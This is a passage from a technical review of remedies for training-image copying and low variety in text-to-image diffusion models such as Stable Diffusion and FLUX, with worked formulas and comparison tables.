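On the 458 prompts that give the same copy with every seed, changing the padding token alone reduces the average similarity with the model's unmodified output to 0.14, and also blanking the end marker reduces it to 0.08. Random tokens leave it at 0.58, random numbers at 0.53 and adjusted embeddings at 0.51. The padding remedy also restores variety between seeds, raising the average LPIPS difference from 0.04 to 0.67.

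An operator who can't change the tokenizer can set 70% of the padding embeddings to zero, starting next to the end marker. This gives a similarity of 0.10. Zeroing all of them often ruins the image.

The main limitation of padding replacement is that it applies only to the first generation of Stable Diffusion. Version 2.1 already pads with exclamation marks, so there is nothing to replace, yet it still produces template copies.

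### Changing attention

Ren and colleagues change the attention scores just before the network turns them into weights. Their method removes all attention to the end marker and padding, and multiplies the start marker's score by a number above 1. The start marker comes before the prompt, so its embedding contains no information about the prompt, and attention that shifts to the marker no longer carries that information.

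Zhao and colleagues found that this fixed rule works better against some kinds of copies than others. With exact copies in version 1.4, the end marker gets unusually high attention, but several other tokens get even more. With template copies in version 2.0, the end marker gets less attention in the early steps than it does with ordinary prompts, so suppressing it helps little.

Their own method, GUARD, therefore looks for the relevant tokens in each prompt. At every denoising step, it does the following:

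1. The network makes the usual predictions with and without the prompt. For each token, the program records the highest attention that any patch of the latent gives it.
2. The program flags tokens whose value is more than τ standard deviations above the average for the prompt.
3. The network makes a third prediction, with the attention scores of the flagged tokens multiplied by a factor α below 1. (This lowers a token's weight only if its score is positive.)
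4. The program steers towards the third prediction and away from the ordinary conditional one:

guided prediction = u + s · (weakened − u) − r · (conditional − u)

Here u is the unconditional prediction, s is the usual guidance scale and r is the strength of the push away from the copy. In the earlier example, u was 0.2 and the conditional prediction was 0.3, which gave 0.95 at a guidance scale of 7.5. If the weakened prediction is 0.24 and r is 1, GUARD gives 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.04 − 0.1 = 0.4.

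Zhao and colleagues tested GUARD on 72 prompts that reliably produce exact copies in version 1.4. It reduced the average similarity to the training image from 0.875 to 0.079, which is about as low as is useful, since 200 ordinary prompts gave 0.074. The CLIP score fell from 0.346 to 0.266. Some loss is expected because a copied image fits its caption unusually well, but 0.266 is also below the 0.299 that the model scores on a sample of its training prompts.

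Lian and colleagues intervene in individual attention heads. Each cross-attention layer consists of several heads, which compute attention in parallel and can respond to different features. For every head in the first four of the 16 layers, the program compares the attention weights with and without the prompt at the first denoising step:

head score = 1 − cosine similarity(weights with prompt, weights with empty prompt)

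It selects the three highest-scoring heads in each layer, 12 in total for version 1.4, and keeps this selection for the rest of the generation. Let H_c be the output of a selected head with the prompt, and H_u its output without it. The program computes the difference R = H_c − H_u and removes the part of H_c that lies in the direction of R:

new output = H_c − λ · (⟨H_c, R⟩ / ‖R‖²) · R

The brackets ⟨ ⟩ stand for the dot product, and λ is normally 1. Suppose that H_c is (3, 1) and H_u is (1, 1). Then R is (2, 0), the part to remove is (3, 0), and the new output is (0, 1). The prompt raised the first value from 1 to 3, but the method lowers it to 0, so it removes more than the prompt added.

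On Webster's 500 prompts, head suppression lowers the average similarity from 0.51 to 0.16 and the CLIP score from 0.30 to 0.26. Setting the selected heads to zero gives the same similarity and a CLIP score of 0.25, so the more selective calculation helps only slightly. Treating all 16 layers lowers the similarity to 0.07 but also lowers the CLIP score to 0.17.

Joo and colleagues blur the attention weights across neighbouring tokens during the first five of 50 steps. Throughout the generation, they also double the weight of the prompt's words and cut the weight of the padding to a tenth. Similarity falls from 0.55 to 0.21, and the CLIP score falls from 0.30 to 0.27.

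A control experiment tested whether the method works simply by weakening guidance. Changing both the direction and the size of the prompt's contribution lowered similarity by 0.20. Changing only the direction lowered it by the same amount, while changing only the size lowered it by 0.05. The attention changes therefore work mainly by steering the image in a different direction, and turning down the guidance scale alone would reduce similarity less.

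### Changing guidance, the latent or the starting noise

Guidance remedies are meant to keep the picture out of the attraction basin during the early steps. Jain and colleagues turned their delayed-guidance experiment into a remedy by switching guidance on when the gap reaches its first low point. A stronger version starts with opposite guidance, which subtracts the prompt's contribution instead of adding it. With the values from the earlier example and a strength of 1, the first prediction would be 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1.

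The drawback is that the early steps determine much of the layout, and during those steps the prompt either has no effect or steers the image away from what it describes. In tests by Lian and colleagues, opposite guidance had a CLIP score of 0.23 at a similarity of 0.19, while other remedies had higher CLIP scores at about the same similarity.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues leave guidance on but limit its effect on the latent. They had noticed that memorized prompts often produce broken pictures with PNDM, a scheduler that reuses predictions from earlier steps. These prompts change the latent too much in a single step, and the scheduler carries the error into later steps. With the DDIM scheduler, the finished pictures look normal, but the unusually large changes still occur.

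To use this, the program first generates pictures from 50 ordinary prompts and records the mean and standard deviation of the size of the change at each step. When it generates a new picture, it computes

deviation = |size of the change − mean| / standard deviation

The program does the same for the size of the estimated finished latent. If both deviations are too large in the early steps, it rescales the estimated latent to its typical size. For strongly memorized prompts, it keeps checking at every step and holds the latent and its changes within their normal ranges. The picture doesn't have to be restarted.

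With this method, none of the pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from Webster's prompts had an SSCD score above 0.5, and the correction added about 0.01 seconds per picture. Partial copies could remain, because they can score below 0.5.

Other methods choose better starting noise. In *Adjusting Initial Noise to Mitigate Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2025) compute the prompt's contribution at the original noise, move the noise slightly in the direction of that contribution, and compute the contribution again. The difference between the two results indicates roughly how to reduce the contribution, so they subtract a multiple of that difference from the original noise and generate the image from the adjusted noise. Jeon and colleagues instead adjust the noise until it lies in a flatter part of the probability landscape. In the comparison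 by Lian and colleagues, both methods often produced blurred pictures or visible artefacts.

### Comparing finished pictures with the training data

An output filter checks the finished picture. The operator first computes a descriptor for every training image, for example with SSCD, and stores the descriptors in a searchable index. For each new picture, the program computes a descriptor, finds the nearest entry in the index, and blocks or regenerates the picture if the similarity is above a threshold.

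Such a search is practical during generation for an operator with enough storage, although Lian and colleagues call it impractical because it involves comparing the picture with individual training images. If a descriptor consists of 512 four-byte numbers, 160 million descriptors take up about 330 GB and two billion about 4 TB. The earlier deduplication of LAION showed that compressed descriptors make a collection of this size searchable.

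Access to the training images is a greater obstacle. A model's developer has them, but someone who downloads the weights may not, and most commercial services don't publish their data. The threshold is also hard to set. With 160 million images to compare against, even a very low error rate per comparison produces many false matches, while a stricter threshold reduces them but misses altered copies. Partial copies could again go unnoticed.

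A smaller index of images that a model is known to copy would take much less storage and computation. The known cases in Stable Diffusion 1.4 need only a few hundred entries. The index could include masked versions of common templates, such as the Shaw Floors room without its carpet. It would not stop copies that nobody has found yet.

### Why the rankings change

The table compares average SSCD similarity scores for Stable Diffusion 1.4 from two studies. Lower scores are better. Kim and No's columns show similarity to the model's unmodified output, and Zhao and colleagues' columns show similarity to the training image.

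| Remedy | 458 strict prompts (Kim and No) | Webster's 500 (Kim and No) | 72 exact copies (Zhao and colleagues) | 143 template copies (Zhao and colleagues) | Webster's 500 (Zhao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 by definition | 1 by definition | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Random tokens | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Adjusted embeddings (Wen and colleagues) | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
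| Attention to the start marker (Ren and colleagues) | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Adjusted starting noise (Han and colleagues) | Not tested | Not tested | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Padding replacement | 0.08 | 0.39 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| GUARD | Not tested | Not tested | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.20 |

The mix of prompts strongly affects how the remedies compare. Ren and colleagues' method is one of the best on exact copies and one of the worst on template copies. The padding replacement does slightly better than their method on the strict prompts but clearly worse on Webster's full list, although their method also lowers the CLIP score more on that list (to 0.26, against 0.29 for the padding replacement). No remedy in the table works well on the 143 template copies, where the best average is 0.48, close to the usual threshold for a copy.

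Tuning matters just as much. Kim and No ran the embedding adjustment with one fixed target for the gap. Zhao and colleagues tried several settings and chose the one with the lowest similarity among those that kept the CLIP score within 15% of a reference value. This gave a similarity of 0.12 on the 72 exact copies. When they chose the setting with the highest CLIP score instead, similarity rose to 0.33 with the embedding adjustment and from 0.08 to 0.21 with GUARD.

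They also tuned every method separately for exact and template copies, but an operator doesn't know in advance which kind a prompt will produce. The result on all 500 prompts, 0.20, is a better guide to ordinary use because one setting had to cover both kinds. For exact copies, they tried values of GUARD's threshold τ from 0.1 to 0.3, which flag tokens with barely more attention than average. This is much less selective than their example threshold of 3, and than the word "surgical" in the paper's title suggests.

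A fairer comparison holds the CLIP score constant. Lian and colleagues report enough settings to do this approximately for Webster's 500 prompts. At a CLIP score of about 0.245, average similarity is 0.11 for head suppression, 0.17 for both starting-noise methods, 0.18 for Ren and colleagues' method and 0.24 for random tokens. Lian and colleagues did not include GUARD or the padding replacement, so these figures don't show which of the newer remedies is best.

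They also measured how long each remedy takes to generate 500 samples with version 1.4:

| Remedy | Seconds for 500 samples |
|---|---|
| Attention to the start marker (Ren and colleagues) | 1,090 |
| Head suppression | 1,115 |
| Adjusted embeddings (Wen and colleagues) | 1,490 |
| Noise from a flatter region (Jeon and colleagues) | 2,075 |
| Adjusted starting noise (Han and colleagues) | 2,385 |
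| Random tokens | 2,765 |
| Opposite guidance (Jain and colleagues) | 5,420 |

These times depend heavily on the code. Inserting a few tokens should add almost no time, and both Zhao and colleagues and Huang, Zhang and colleagues measured nearly the same time with random tokens as without a remedy. Ren and colleagues' method is the fastest in this table but the slowest in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, at 15.3 seconds per picture compared with 11.0 for GUARD and 7.6 without a remedy. Jeon and colleagues' method takes about four seconds per sample here but 50 seconds in *Broken Memories*. Operators should therefore time a remedy on their own system before rejecting it as too slow.

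### Does copying depend on a few components?

If a few parts of the network were responsible for a copy, an operator could switch them off without changing the rest. *Finding NeMo* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that looks for neurons in the cross-attention layers that are active for a particular memorized prompt and deactivates them.

Lian and colleagues support the idea by comparing attention heads. Weakening the three highest-scoring heads in each of the first four layers reduced copying considerably, weakening three random heads had a moderate effect, and weakening the three lowest-scoring heads did almost nothing. Their selection also agrees with NeMo's well beyond chance. The highest-scoring heads contained 77% of the neurons that NeMo had identified in those layers, whereas three random heads out of the eight in each layer of version 1.4 would contain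 about 38%.

*Finding DoRI* disputes that the components removed by pruning are where the memorized image is stored. It reports that after pruning, the original prompt no longer triggers the copy, but the network can still produce it from other inputs.

The results of Zhao and colleagues are also evidence against the idea that a very small set of heads is responsible for copying. For exact copies, the average similarity was at least 0.3 when they weakened attention in only some heads of the chosen layers, compared with about 0.1 when they weakened it in all the heads. For template copies, the number of heads made little difference. They selected heads by how strongly each one focused on a trigger token, whereas Lian and colleagues used a different score, so the two experiments don't directly contradict each other.

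The head study's own results suggest that copying doesn't depend on the early layers alone. When Lian and colleagues left the first four layers untouched and suppressed heads in the other 12, the similarity still fell from 0.51 to 0.22, though the CLIP score also dropped sharply. They also select the heads separately for each prompt, so they have not identified one fixed set that stores all copied images.

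The two sides largely measure different things. NeMo and the head study show that a few components can be essential for a particular prompt to reproduce a training image. *Finding DoRI* shows that disabling those components doesn't delete the image from the model. Disabling them may be enough for a hosted service, because users can't change the network or feed it arbitrary embeddings. It is not enough for a model with public weights, since anyone can re-enable the components or look for another way to generate the image.

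### What an operator can use

Someone who builds on another company's API can usually only change the prompt and check the finished pictures. Rephrasing the prompt is worth trying before inserting random tokens, because random tokens weaken the prompt's meaning. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, a paraphrase alone substantially reduced the similarity. Comparing pictures from two to four seeds can reveal complete collapse across seeds, but confirming a copy requires a reverse image search or an index of images to protect.

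An operator who runs the generation pipeline can also change the tokenizer, the starting noise, the guidance schedule and the latent between steps. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, padding replacement is the obvious first choice because it is simple, needs no detector and works very well on exact copies. For version 2, monitoring how much the latent changes is more promising than changing the padding. The pipeline also provides both noise predictions, so the operator can use the gap between them as a warning with little extra computation.

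With full access to the network's internals, users can apply GUARD, head suppression and the other attention remedies. These are the better options for template copies, but they may need adapting to each architecture. When Joo and colleagues applied their Stable Diffusion settings to DeepFloyd IF without further tuning, template copies fell only by about half, from 56 to 29 out of 144 pictures. On Stable Diffusion 3, GUARD reduced the average similarity from 0.34 to 0.17 on the 39 weakly matching prompts mentioned earlier.

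The available tests show little harm to ordinary prompts. Kim and No tried the padding replacement on 1,500 prompts of similar length to the memorized ones, and the average CLIP score fell from 0.35 to 0.34. Head suppression left the average score unchanged at 0.339 on 500 captions of everyday photographs. Zhao and colleagues found no significant difference on 200 LAION prompts, but they tested only the weakened attention, not the full GUARD method, which also pushes away from the ordinary prediction. These results are all averages, so a few prompts could still produce much worse pictures than before.

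Treating only flagged prompts reduces this risk but lets more copies through. Joo and colleagues combined their remedy with the gap detector, set to flag 5% of ordinary prompts. The average similarity on the memorized prompts fell from 0.55 to 0.35, compared with 0.21 when they treated every prompt. Image quality, scored by a model trained on human preferences, hardly changed across all ordinary prompts but fell noticeably for the 5% flagged by mistake.

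## Near-identical pictures without copying

Few prompts make a model copy a training image, but many recent models give similar pictures each time they are run on the same ordinary prompt. *It's Never Too Late* (Harrington, Koepke and colleagues, 2026) shows SDXL-Turbo and FLUX.1 schnell, two models that need only a few denoising steps, producing much the same cat with every seed. FLUX.1-dev, which takes many steps, has the same problem. In *Don't Settle at the Mode!*, Bhat, Parihar and colleagues (2026) asked it for "a portrait photo of a woman" and got nearly interchangeable portraits.

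This collapse is much milder than the kind that comes with copying. On the 458 strict prompts of Kim and No, the average LPIPS difference between seeds was 0.04. Using prompts from GenEval, a benchmark of 553 short descriptions of objects, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured 0.53 for FLUX.2 klein, a four-step model, and 0.63 for SDXL-Turbo in *Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling*. None of these studies searched the training data for matches, but the details in these pictures change from seed to seed, whereas those of a copied photograph normally stay the same.

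SDXL-Turbo's lack of variety hardly shows in its LPIPS score of 0.63, which is close to the 0.67 that Kim and No reached after restoring variety. LPIPS counts even a shifted whisker as a difference, while a user who wants different ideas cares more about the breed, pose, setting and style.

### Measuring variety

Most studies generate a small set of pictures per prompt and average the distance over all pairs:

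average distance = 2 / (B(B − 1)) · Σ d(f(x_i), f(x_j)), over all pairs i < j

B is the number of pictures, f is a network that turns a picture into a list of features, and d is a distance between two lists. Besides LPIPS and SSCD, researchers use DINOv2, a network that learned visual features from images without captions, and DreamSim, which was trained to agree with human judgements of similarity.

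An average over pairs can hide how the variety is distributed. The Vendi score treats the set as a whole. The program fills a table with the similarity of every pair, computes the table's eigenvalues, and divides them by their sum to get shares p_1 to p_B. The score is

Vendi = exp(−Σ p_i · ln p_i)

It estimates the number of effectively different pictures in the set, from 1 if all are identical to B if none has anything in common with another. Some made-up sets of four pictures show how it differs from the average distance, here taken as 1 minus the similarity:

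| Set of four pictures | Average distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 1 |
| Three identical, one unrelated | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| Every pair has a similarity of 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.93 |
| All unrelated | 1 | 4 |

The two middle sets have the same average distance, but a user would probably find the one with three identical pictures less useful. Harrington and colleagues asked people which of two sets had more variety. Participants preferred sets that a program had optimised with whole-set measures to those optimised with average DINOv2 distance.

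Vendi scores can be compared only between sets of the same size scored with the same network. In Shi and colleagues' tests, sets of four pictures from FLUX.2 klein averaged 1.73, which means they had less variety than two completely different pictures. Kim, Um and Ye (2025), in *Diverse Text-to-Image Generation via Contrastive Noise Optimization*, report a score of 4.69 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, but out of a maximum of 5 rather than 4.

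A detailed prompt leaves less open, so low variety isn't always a fault. On prompts averaging 67 words, the DreamSim distance for FLUX.1 schnell was 0.20, compared with 0.31 on the short GenEval prompts. The score can't show how much of the difference comes from following the prompt and how much from unnecessary repetition.

Harrington and colleagues found several ways a program can raise a variety score without producing useful alternatives. When it maximised DreamSim distance, it sometimes blurred one of the pictures. When it maximised differences in colour, it chose plain backgrounds in different colours. Maximising LPIPS favoured changes to what was already there, so if the first picture lacked the surfboard that the prompt asked for, the later ones lacked it too.

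A variety score therefore needs to be read alongside a measure of quality and the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt. The usual quality measures, HPSv2 and PickScore, come from networks trained on human preferences between pictures. These scores are less reliable if the remedy optimises them. In one experiment on SDXL-Turbo, a program that rewarded a high CLIP score raised it from 0.335 to 0.368, while PickScore, which the program did not optimise, fell slightly from 0.224 to 0.219.

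### How guidance crowds pictures together

Classifier-free guidance, which multiplies the prompt's contribution at each step, is the best-understood cause. A common explanation is that it samples from a sharpened distribution, proportional to

p(x | prompt)^γ · p(x)^(1 − γ)

where γ is the guidance scale. This would favour pictures that are much more likely with the prompt than without it. But guidance does not actually sample from this distribution, because adding noise to the sharpened distribution gives a different result from sharpening the noisy ones.

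In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) derived exactly what classifier-free guidance does in a simplified case. They model the pictures for a prompt as several bell curves of equal width, one for each type of picture, with centres equally far from a common middle. They model pictures made without a prompt as a single bell curve around that middle, because these pictures are usually much worse, so the unconditional model is probably only a rough approximation of the data.

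In their one-dimensional example, half the pictures for the prompt lie around −3 and half around 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. Without the prompt, they lie around 0 with the same standard deviation. Guidance has two effects:

1. It multiplies each group's distance from the middle by γ and its variance by γ as well. At γ = 10, the groups would lie around −30 and 30 with a standard deviation of √10, or 3.16.
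2. To produce this enlarged distribution, the sampler would have to start from noise with a standard deviation of 3.16 too. It still draws ordinary noise with a standard deviation of 1, so the starting points are too close to zero and the results crowd towards the picture that grows from zero noise.

In one dimension, denoising keeps the samples in order, which makes the result easy to calculate. Take a starting value of 1. In noise with a standard deviation of 3.16, 62.4% of values would be lower. The sample therefore ends at the point that has 62.4% of the enlarged distribution below it, which is 27.8. As a formula:

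end point = F⁻¹(Φ(start / √γ))

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value, and F does the same for the enlarged distribution. The formula gives these results for the right-hand group:

| | Guidance 1 | Guidance 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the group in the enlarged distribution | 3 | 30 |
| Median of the actual samples | 3.0 | 27.0 |
| Range of the middle half | 2.3 to 3.7 | 25.6 to 28.2 |
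| Share of samples beyond the centre | 50% | 3% |

Guidance has moved the group nine times as far from the middle but made it only about twice as wide, and the outer half of the enlarged bell curve is almost empty. In pictures, the larger distance appears as exaggerated features, and the empty outer half appears as missing variations.

Each group still contains half the samples, because the example is symmetrical and zero noise leads to the point midway between the groups. If the groups are unequal, zero noise leads into the larger one. If 60% of the pictures lie around −3, the same calculation puts 79% of the samples in that group at guidance 10. The sharpened distribution would put 98% there, so the common explanation considerably overstates the loss in this case.

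Pfrommer and colleagues conclude that the collapse is bounded, since their formula never puts all the samples at a single point. This is true of the spread within a group, but in the unequal example, the smaller group's share of the samples still shrinks toward zero as guidance increases.

Researchers tested the direction of the effect on the nine-billion-parameter base version of FLUX.2 klein. The prompts left one simple choice open, such as whether an animal faces left or right or which of two colours a flower has. Of 54 candidate prompts, they kept the 29 for which both options occurred reasonably often without extra guidance. They generated pictures from the same 512 starting noises at guidance scales from 1 to 12, and a vision-language model labelled each picture.

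To predict which option would become more common, they needed the picture generated from zero noise. Starting from exactly zero gave flat or striped images, because the network was never trained on such input. So they started from ordinary noise with the coarse patterns removed and the fine grain kept. If eight such starts all led to the same option, they predicted that option. As guidance increased, the predicted option became more common in the examples they highlight, but the other did not disappear, even at a guidance scale of 12.

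These results support the theory's prediction about which pictures become more common. They are weaker evidence of the effect's typical size, because the main figure shows the five prompts with the largest increases among those that began nearly balanced. The model also assumes that pictures with and without a prompt have the same spread within each bell curve, which the researchers call unrealistic.

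Starting from wider noise, an easy remedy the theory might seem to suggest, worked poorly when Kim and colleagues tried it on Stable Diffusion 1.5. With 2.5% wider noise, the average SSCD similarity between pictures fell only from 0.162 to 0.160. With 15% wider noise, it rose to 0.211 and quality dropped sharply. Pfrommer and colleagues also got heavily distorted pictures from wider noise. The real network can only handle the amount of noise it was trained on, so a workable remedy has to change the noise more carefully.

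### Distillation into fewer steps

Guidance can't be the only cause, because some models lose variety even when they run without it. Many of these are distilled models, which developers make by training a "student" network to produce in one to four steps what the original "teacher" produces in dozens. Shi and colleagues cite several studies that found near-identical pictures from such models, including *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models* by Gandikota and Bau (2026).

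One likely reason is that the student learns from guided pictures. Pfrommer and colleagues point out that developers routinely distil guided samplers into a single network, which inherits any skew that guidance introduced. Lowering the guidance scale afterwards may not help, because the skew is already in the weights. Some methods, including the one behind SDXL-Turbo, also use a discriminator, which can allow the same loss of variety as in a GAN.

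The first step also determines more of the finished picture in a distilled model. Kim and colleagues compared the networks' first estimates of that picture and found that few-step models produced much clearer ones. In an ordinary model, the first estimate is blurred and later steps can still develop it in different directions, but a four-step model has little opportunity to do this.

In their measurements for captions of everyday photographs, the average SSCD similarity between images from different seeds was 0.217 with SDXL and 0.287 with SDXL-Lightning, a four-step model distilled from it. These figures come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough and settings other than distillation may have contributed to the difference.

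The same study suggests that models can lose variety without distillation. Stable Diffusion 3, with 28 steps, had a similarity of 0.303, slightly higher than the 0.301 of the distilled FLUX.1 schnell. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had only 0.166. The newer models follow prompts better and produce better pictures, but their pictures are also more alike. These figures don't show how much of the difference comes from the training data, the architecture or the slightly higher guidance scale used for Stable Diffusion 3.

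### Training on reward scores

Developers also train finished models further to produce pictures that score highly with a reward model, such as a network that predicts human preferences. The reward model usually scores each picture separately, so ten nearly identical good pictures score as high as ten different good ones.

To stop the model from changing too much, developers commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the original distribution p_0. The ideal result of this training is

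p(x) ∝ p_0(x) · exp(r(x) / β)

where r(x) is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that a prompt leads equally often to close-ups and to wide shots, and that close-ups score 0.1 higher. With β = 0.05, the odds become e² to 1, so 88% of the pictures are close-ups. With β = 0.02 they become e⁵ to 1, and more than 99% are. A slight preference in the reward model can thus remove almost all the variety.

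This calculation gives the end point of perfect training, but real training usually stops earlier. Training can also reach a high reward without repetition if several kinds of picture score equally well. One way to reduce repetition is to reward the set of pictures as a whole. Bhat and colleagues mention a training method that does this with a determinantal point process, which, like the Vendi score, depends on all the similarities in a set.

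### Weakening the prompt in the early steps

The remedies below leave the model's weights unchanged. The early denoising steps determine most of the layout, so several of the remedies reduce the prompt's influence during those steps, which gives the starting noise more influence.

CADS, the condition-annealed diffusion sampler, adds random noise to the prompt's embeddings. It works as follows:

1. The program encodes the prompt as usual.
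2. In the early denoising steps, it mixes a large amount of noise into the embeddings, different for each picture.
3. It reduces this noise according to a fixed schedule, so the later steps use the exact prompt and can add the details it asks for.

CADS needs no extra network evaluations, and Kim and colleagues found that it increased generation time by only 0.3% on Stable Diffusion 1.5. It lowered the similarity between images from different seeds from 0.166 to 0.133 on that model, but made almost no difference on Stable Diffusion 3 (0.303 to 0.296). Its effect depends heavily on the noise schedule, which has to suit the model.

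The gain in diversity can come with noticeably lower scores for prompt match and human preference. On FLUX.2 klein, Shi and colleagues found that CADS raised the Vendi score from 1.73 to 2.58 but lowered the CLIP score from 0.338 to 0.323 and the HPSv2 score from 0.313 to 0.288. They wrote their own version of CADS because the original code was not public, so a better-tuned schedule might lower these scores less.

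Another remedy applies the full guidance scale only within a chosen interval of the sampling run, which usually leaves out the noisiest steps. The program uses the ordinary prediction with the prompt for the remaining steps. The early steps then keep more of the variety in the starting noise, while the later ones still sharpen the picture. Jain and colleagues use the same principle when they delay guidance to reduce copying.

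This remedy also saves computation. With 50 steps and guidance on for 20 of them, a picture takes 70 network evaluations instead of 100. The operator could instead lower the guidance scale at every step, but Bhat and colleagues note that this is a poor trade-off because the more varied pictures often don't follow the prompt. Neither approach helps much with a distilled model that has guidance built into its weights.

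### Pushing pictures apart during denoising

The remedies above treat each picture separately, so two pictures in a set can still turn out alike by chance. Particle guidance generates the whole set together. At each step, it computes how similar the unfinished latents are and moves each one slightly away from the others.

It had little effect in recent tests. The Vendi score rose from 2.01 to 2.05 on FLUX.1 schnell and from 1.73 to 1.76 on FLUX.2 klein. These models take only four steps, which leaves few opportunities to intervene, but the effect was also modest on models that take 50. On SDXL, Kim and colleagues found that it lowered similarity from 0.217 to 0.205, while the share of pictures that looked realistic compared with real photographs fell sharply.

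Bhat and colleagues think the latent is the wrong place to intervene. When they added random noise to FLUX's latents during generation, the pictures lost texture and became corrupted. When they added noise to the features inside the network, the pictures became more varied with only mild artefacts. Their method therefore separates the features:

1. The program passes the whole batch through the first two of the network's 57 blocks.
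2. It measures the similarity between the pictures' features and changes the features to reduce it, repeating this several times.
3. It passes the changed features through the second block again, which pulls them back towards values the network can use.
4. It mixes the result with the changed features, at 40% and 60%, and runs the remaining blocks as usual.

The program does this only in roughly the first fifth of the denoising process. It is fast because the calculation stays within one block and doesn't trace effects back through the earlier ones. According to Bhat and colleagues, it achieves variety comparable to selecting from a large pool in a fraction of the time. A larger share of the corrected features in the mix improves prompt match but loses some variety.

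### Optimising the starting noise

The program can also choose better starting noise without changing the sampler. These methods make the pictures in a set differ from one another, whereas the noise adjustments against copying weaken the prompt's influence on a single picture.

Harrington and colleagues start with four samples of random noise and generate a picture from each. Their program scores the set for variety and each picture for quality, then calculates how every value in the starting noise affects the scores. It changes the noise to improve the scores and repeats the process until it reaches a target or runs out of time. A penalty keeps the overall size of the noise normal. For FLUX.1 schnell, the program also returns to an earlier version of the noise if quality drops too far.

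On SDXL-Turbo, this raised the Vendi score from 2.00 to the maximum of 4.00. This increase overstates the improvement, because the program had optimised a closely related measure on the same features. The DreamSim distance, which it did not optimise, rose from 0.26 to 0.46. On FLUX.1 schnell, the Vendi score rose from 2.01 to 2.75, while HPSv2 fell from 0.304 to 0.293. In a separate SDXL-Turbo comparison, people judged the optimised sets more varied than ordinary ones for 89% of the 80 prompts.

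Each round of optimisation takes 0.35 seconds for SDXL-Turbo and 1.09 seconds for FLUX.1 schnell on an A100. The experiments allowed up to 150 rounds per set for SDXL-Turbo (about 52 seconds) and 80 for FLUX.1 schnell (about 87 seconds), which is slow for models whose main advantage is speed.

Most of the changes affected the coarse patterns in the noise, such as a slightly darker left half. This fits the experiments by Pfrommer and colleagues, in which noise without coarse patterns led to typical, centred compositions. The finding also led Harrington and colleagues to a much simpler remedy called pink noise. The program splits ordinary noise into patterns of different sizes, strengthens the coarse ones slightly, and rescales the result to its original overall strength. Without optimisation, this raised the DreamSim distance from 0.26 to 0.30 on SDXL-Turbo, with no loss in HPSv2, and from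 0.31 to 0.36 on FLUX.1 schnell, with a small loss. Strengthening the coarse patterns further produced patchy artefacts.

Shi and colleagues use the same observation to make optimisation faster. Their method, MoNO, generates the pictures one after another:

1. It generates the first picture normally and stores its DINOv2 features.
2. For the next picture, it draws new noise and lets the network estimate the finished picture in one step. The estimate is rough but shows the main structure.
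3. It measures how much of the estimate's features the earlier pictures already cover.
4. It changes the coarse part of the noise to reduce this overlap, leaves the fine grain alone, and generates the picture with the normal sampler.

Step 4 rotates the coarse part, so its length stays the same:

new coarse part = u · cos φ + r · h · sin φ

Here u is the old coarse part, r is its length, h is a direction of length 1 at right angles to u that reduces the overlap, and φ is the angle. If u is (2, 0), h is (0, 1) and φ is 20°, the new coarse part is (1.88, 0.68), which still has length 2. The network therefore receives noise of the usual size even after a large change. On FLUX.2 klein, a version that kept the length fixed but also allowed changes to the fine grain scored 0.255 on HPSv2, compared with 0.294 for the full method.

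Four rounds of MoNO raised the Vendi score on FLUX.2 klein from 1.73 to 2.59, practically the same as CADS, with a better CLIP score (0.332 against 0.323). A single round reached a Vendi score of 2.17 and a CLIP score of 0.336. On the single-step SDXL-Turbo, four rounds raised the Vendi score from 1.94 to 2.37 and left HPSv2 unchanged.

Kim and colleagues optimise the noise with even less computation. Their program makes the same kind of one-step estimate from each starting noise, pushes the estimates apart, and pulls each one back towards its original version to preserve the content. It replaces the compute-heavy calculation through the network with an approximation, so three rounds add about 5% to 9% to the generation time. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, similarity fell from 0.166 to 0.132, and the CLIP score hardly changed.

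The evidence for this method is mixed. In the paper's timing experiment, the Vendi score rose only from 4.802 to 4.804 out of 5. Shi and colleagues also found very little gain with their version on FLUX.2 klein. However, the original study reports a clear drop in similarity on FLUX.1 schnell, from 0.301 to 0.223.

Prompts that describe a relationship between objects are particularly difficult. For "A dog holding a yellow frisbee in its mouth", ordinary sampling put the frisbee in the dog's mouth, but CADS, particle guidance and the optimised noise could all lose this detail. Pulling the estimates back more strongly restored it but reduced variety somewhat.

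### Selecting from a larger pool

The most direct remedy is to generate more pictures than needed and keep a varied selection. Group Inference, the method that most recent studies use for comparison, starts with 64 candidates and narrows them down in stages before the pictures are finished. It favours candidates that match the prompt, as measured by CLIP, and differ from one another, as measured by DINO.

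A larger pool helps only if the model sometimes produces the missing kind of picture. If a black cat appears with 2% of seeds, a set of four pictures has about an 8% chance of including one, and a set of 64 has about a 73% chance. If it appears with only 0.1% of seeds, the chance with 64 pictures is about 6%. Optimising the noise can be a more direct way to find such rare pictures than trying random seeds.

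Selection is also slow. On SDXL-Turbo it took 11.2 seconds per set, while Harrington and colleagues achieved more variety in 2.07 seconds by optimising. Their comparison favours optimising, which started from pink noise while selection started from ordinary noise. When both used pink noise, optimising needed 12 rounds, or about 4.1 seconds, which is still less than half the time.

The table compares the remedies on two four-step models, using GenEval prompts and sets of four pictures. The FLUX.1 schnell results come from Harrington and colleagues, and the FLUX.2 klein results come from Shi and colleagues. NegToMe pushes a picture's features away from those of reference pictures.

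| Remedy | Vendi, FLUX.1 schnell | CLIP score | HPSv2 | Vendi, FLUX.2 klein | CLIP score | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.01 | 0.332 | 0.304 | 1.73 | 0.338 | 0.313 |
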